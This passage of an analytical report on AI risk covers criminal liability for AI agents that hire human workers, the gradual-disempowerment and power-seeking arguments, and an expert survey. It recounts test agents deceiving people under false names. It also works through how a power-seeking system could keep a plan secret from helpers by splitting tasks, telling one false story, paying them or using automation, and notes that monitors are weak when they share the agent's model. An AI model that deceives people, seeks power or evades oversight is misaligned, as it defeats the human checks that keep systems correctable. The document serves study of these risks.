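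Krook assesses four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes and none in nine. These counts overstate the liability gap, because five of the nine are for the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario, and because a conviction requires only one guilty party. The gap is real only in scenarios where every entry in the row is "no", as in the first row if the worker knew nothing.

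AISI's test nearly provided a real example. If the maintainer had approved the malicious code and it had damaged other people's computers, he would have been an innocent agent. AISI's staff had set up a security exercise and intended no attack on anyone outside it. The developer had supplied a model for testing, with filters that AISI then turned off. It is hard to see how a prosecutor could have charged either AISI's staff or the developer with an intentional crime.

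That would not have left the victims without any remedy. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, so a civil court could have considered whether AISI should have left the internet connection open. The gap Krook identifies is mostly in criminal punishment. He is right that this matters, because the threat of punishment can deter people who can afford to pay damages.

The same problem arises when software encourages a crime instead of organising it. English law can treat someone who encourages a crime as guilty of it, and Krook cites a ruling that a few approving words are enough. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika chatbot companion that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." By Krook's account, the judge who sentenced Chail found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. A friend who had written the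 same words might have been prosecuted too. The judge did not decide whether Replika's maker bore any responsibility.

Krook rejects making AI agents themselves liable, because a user whose agent was punished could simply start another. He instead proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness. Users and hired workers would be liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for harm to the public. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI agent's safeguards.

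This seems fairest for users, who choose what accounts and money an AI agent can reach and can check what it does with them. It is much harder to justify for workers. A person who telephones a library for a few dollars knows less than anyone else involved and has no way to investigate the client. Krook himself points out that when the user is untraceable, the worker may be the only human the police can find, which gives the police a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. The worker would then be another moral crumple zone, blamed for a system he could not see or control.

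Marketplaces could reduce the risk before any crime occurs. Mehta and Deshkumar want them to label clients accurately, warn workers about suspicious types of task and stop clients from closing a listing without paying or formally rejecting the people who did the work. They also want a human to approve the riskiest listings. This would help with the legal problem too, because someone would have read the request and could be asked why they approved it.

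## From these cases to catastrophe: the arguments and what experts think

AISI's agent failed to get its malicious code into the open-source project, and none of the other cases threatened humanity as a whole. Some researchers worry that larger versions could cause an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines roughly as an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could realistically go. In the slow version of the argument, institutions hand so many decisions to software that people can no longer take them back. In the fast version, an AI system with its own aims gains power by using people.

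### The slow argument

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, set out a version of the slow argument in 2019, and Kulveit and colleagues made a broader case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Software gets better than people at more and more of the work of institutions, so institutions hand decisions to it.
2. The software pursues proxies, because people can most easily train it towards results they can measure.
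3. Institutions that hold back lose money, customers or influence to those that do not.
4. Institutions come to need people less, so strikes, boycotts and votes lose their force.
5. By the time people see that the results are bad, they no longer have the means to correct them.

Most of the reasoning about measurement comes from Christiano, who argues that firms, governments and individuals pursue a mixture of goals, and that those who pursue measurable ones do better and come to control more resources. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with the economy, culture and the state. According to the summary of their view in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), each could stop serving human preferences because of its own incentives. Nobody has to intend this, and *Gradual Disempowerment* claims that it could happen without any single transformative advance in AI.

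The claim that governments will stop listening to people they don't need has some historical support. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares the situation to countries whose governments earn most of their income from oil instead of their citizens' work, and so have less reason to look after them. The paper says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. That fits the slow argument better, since people could remain prosperous while permanently losing influence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. Norway is a harder case for the argument. It was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so good institutions may survive a source of income that needs few workers.

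The loss of influence might also be uneven. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against autonomous AI agents. In the first stage, the winners would still be people, and some of them might gain influence.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never notice a loss of cultural influence, because culture forms the preferences by which they judge it. A whole society would then have the same problem as the viewer whose feed has changed her tastes. The worry is reasonable, but if contentment counts as a sign of capture, no survey could count against the claim. Users' complaints about Facebook's 2018 ranking change also show that people notice more than the paper suggests.

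### Can people still take the decisions back?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has challenged Christiano on several of these steps. He doubts that measurable goals always win, because pursuing a bad metric can hurt a firm. For instance, a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximises sustainable revenue. Christiano replies that long-term profit and survival are also measurable. Both points concern what is good for the firm, but an insurer can survive for decades while wrongly ending patients' care, as long as few of them appeal. Competition may therefore remove metrics that hurt the company without removing those that hurt other people.

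Ngo also points out that machines overtook human muscle long ago without people losing control of the future, and he expects AI to make people better at steering the future. Christiano agrees that the benefits could be enormous. But he says that physical power is about equally useful for any long-term goal, whereas automated reasoning may be much better at pursuing goals that people can measure, or goals that training happens to produce. People could then be better off and still have a shrinking share of influence.

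Their disagreement about Facebook's feed matters most for the evidence on recommender systems. Ngo thinks the feed weakly steers society towards polarisation, but that even many more such feeds would not be very worrying for the long-term future. Christiano goes further, saying the feed steers the world towards polarisation only as a toaster steers it towards toast. He thinks A/B testing is closer to real steering, because testing more users over longer periods would push the world towards whatever the company was selecting for. If Ngo and Christiano are right, studies of today's feeds are weak evidence for the slow argument, even when the studies show that a feed changed people.

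Ngo's hardest question is why people could not just replace bad systems with better ones. Christiano answers that the technical problem may be too hard, change may come too fast, and people may lose the ability to understand or affect what the systems are doing. He also allows that a slow decline could end abruptly, when people finally try to replace the systems and fail.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios assume, openly or not, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption needs a defence because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investment, and a society in serious trouble might not sustain all three. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the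 rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

Whether people can reverse a delegation, then, matters more than how much they delegate. In several of the cases so far, they could. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and the Justice Department got limits on RealPage's software. Correction can also be slow, as in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's forecasts, and a law school cannot cancel the ranking its applicants read. None of these examples is close to a permanent loss of control, but they suggest that correction is easiest when one identifiable company runs the software and can turn it off without losing too much.

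Competition could raise that cost, but does not always. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also gain from being first but haven't abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation, liability and market pressure. He finds climate change a less comforting example, since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem continued to grow.

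### The fast argument

Carlsmith divides his argument into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain and keep power, and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
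3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal may have reason to gain power and to resist people who try to stop it. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later. He calls his estimate highly unstable, and small changes in the premises do change the result a lot. If all six premises had the same probability, raising it from about 61 to about 68 per cent would double the total from 5 to 10 per cent.

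Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why people might use a system likely to seek power. In it, a laboratory has genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about being helpful and would seize power if that brought them more food. In a pandemic, people would still press the scientists to use them, and politicians who declined their help would lose to those who accepted it.

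"Fast" is a slightly misleading name for this argument, because Carlsmith says that serious risks can arise without any sudden jump in ability, and that many competing systems, not only a single one, could disempower people. *Why do we need social singularity?* nonetheless lists Carlsmith with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Bostrom and others as writers who expect AI systems to seize control rapidly. This argument differs from the slow one in that the software itself seeks power.

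At first, such a system would have no body, no money and no legal standing. Carlsmith suggests it could get people to work for it through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion. The case reports contain small examples of payment for odd jobs, persuasion under false names and threats to a man's reputation. He adds that a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. Its customers and suppliers would have little reason to object.

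These cases are weaker evidence that AI systems will have lasting aims of their own. AISI's agents deceived people while trying to complete a test, and the incident report contains no evidence that they wanted power for any other purpose. Still, Carlsmith would probably count the incident as a "warning shot", meaning misaligned behaviour in a system weak enough for people to catch. He expects warning shots to become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will detect. If so, a few years without one could mean that systems had become safer or only that they were more careful to avoid detection.

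### Would somebody notice?

An obvious reply to the fast argument is that needing people is a weakness. People notice strange requests, ask questions and refuse, as the maintainer in AISI's test did. A plan that needs many of them ought to be hard to keep secret.

Suppose a plan needs 60 helpers, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays hidden is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. If each helper has only a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays hidden is about 74 per cent. The table gives the chance of secrecy for other numbers of helpers.

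| Helpers | Each exposes it with probability 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% | 74% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 13% | 37% |

So the check depends heavily on the probability that any one helper exposes the plan, which nobody has measured. The helper has to notice something wrong and report it, and somebody has to believe the report and act in time. If half of the helpers noticed, two in five of those reported it, and one report in four led to action, the probability would be 5 per cent. If only one in 25 of those who noticed reported it, the probability would fall to 0.5 per cent. About 0.2 per cent of naviHealth's patients allegedly appealed, which suggests that low rates of complaint are realistic even among people with a strong reason to complain.

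The 60 helpers would probably not act independently, because the same system would recruit them all and could tell them all the same story. If they all believed a false story, they would be a much weaker check than 60 people who think for themselves. Suppose the story is equally likely to be good or poor, and each helper has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the plan if the story is good and a 9.5 per cent chance if it is poor. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that the plan stays hidden rises from 5 per cent to about 37 per cent, almost entirely because of the cases where the story is good.

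Contact between helpers can also make exposure more likely. A van driver and a locksmith who each find a job slightly odd may do nothing until they meet. Helpers also differ, and one well-placed sceptic can matter more than all the others. If 59 helpers each have a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing a plan, and a sixtieth, an auditor, has a 90 per cent chance, the plan stays hidden only about 7 per cent of the time. A careful system would therefore try to avoid needing the auditor.

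Refusals make secrecy harder to keep too, even when the people who refuse tell nobody at first. If half of those asked say no, the system has to approach about 120 people to find 60. If each person approached has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing the secret, the chance of keeping it drops from 74 to 55 per cent. But on a marketplace full of willing workers, refusals may be rare and replacements quick to find.

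Dividing a plan into harmless errands makes any one helper less likely to expose it, since a request to telephone a library may not seem suspicious. Good pay, fear of blackmail and a convincing company name also make exposure less likely. Accurate labels for AI clients, protection for people who report them and a habit of asking what a job is for would make it more likely. Carlsmith notes that laboratories and factories are hard to hide, so a plan that needed them would attract more attention than one that needed only a few errands. He also expects people to have better tools for detecting misbehaviour by then, including other AI systems.

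Even exposing a system might not be enough to stop it. Carlsmith thinks a system could eventually operate openly with some human support or tolerance. Users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o knew what they were defending, and there was no secret to reveal.

### When the helpers are machines

Automation may remove this check altogether. Carlsmith points out that a power-seeking system could control automated factories, vehicles and laboratories more easily than ones that need people. If machines replaced 54 of the 60 helpers, and each of the remaining six had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan, it would stay hidden about 74 per cent of the time. Making all 60 people ten times less likely to expose the plan would have about the same effect.

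The slow and fast arguments are connected because an institution that automates its work to keep up with competitors also dismisses the people who might have refused a bad order. These people may have been a check on human leaders as well as on software, since soldiers can refuse to fire and clerks can leak documents.

The people who stay may also become worse at noticing problems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and they lose skills they no longer practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take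 over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train agents on the approvals of tired overseers and so reinforce behaviour the overseers failed to question. They are defending a position, and some of the research they cite on lasting loss of skill is preliminary. But even an overseer whose skills are intact will miss things if she cannot read everything an agent writes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, and build pauses into the software at important decisions.

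Software could do some of the monitoring, since it doesn't get bored and can read every message an agent sends. But if the monitors and the agent are copies of one model, a misleading story that gets past one monitor may get past them all, so 60 monitors could be little better than one.

### What 272 experts judged

Nobody has observed either kind of catastrophe, so estimates of their probability rest on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of such judgements. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

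The experts considered 24 risks but rated the severity only of those they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they adopt practical, cost-effective safeguards.

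The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four risks closest to the two arguments.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, including persuasion and manipulation | 21.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |

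These figures concern catastrophic harm, which Saeri and colleagues defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as a global collapse of democracy. They are not probabilities that humanity will lose control, because a cyberattack could cause losses that large without that happening. The risks also overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

Loss of human agency was one of the 24 risks, and 127 of the experts said they knew about it. It was not among the five risks rated most severe. One expert gave it a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 5 per cent with safeguards, and mentioned gradual disempowerment as a reason. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and could no longer "just turn it off". A related risk, that people trust or rely on AI too much, ranked 20th of 24 for severity but eighth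 when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. This may mean that measuring severity in deaths and dollars misses part of what concerns people about dependence. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts find sudden harms easier to imagine on such a scale than gradual ones, which would bias the ratings against the argument for gradual catastrophe.

The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are, especially for dangerous capabilities, conflicting goals and concentration of power, which have no past record to consult. Some doubted the premise of the fast argument. One wrote that harm would occur because of human values imprinted on a model, "not because AI has its own goals". The experts agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. They rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to governments and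 the developers of general-purpose AI.

There are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the panel had no record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, though the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths and the survey defined it as one million. The published margin of error for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, measures uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, not about the risk itself. Agreement after three rounds may also reflect panel members moving towards the group's view.

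The rankings and written reasons are more useful. They show that many people who study these systems take both competition and misaligned AI seriously, and expect affordable safeguards to reduce the danger without removing it. But most of them based their judgments on much the same papers and incidents, so their 272 opinions amount to far fewer than 272 independent pieces of evidence. The respondents also answered before AISI's agents contacted real people under false names, which could reasonably have changed some of their estimates.
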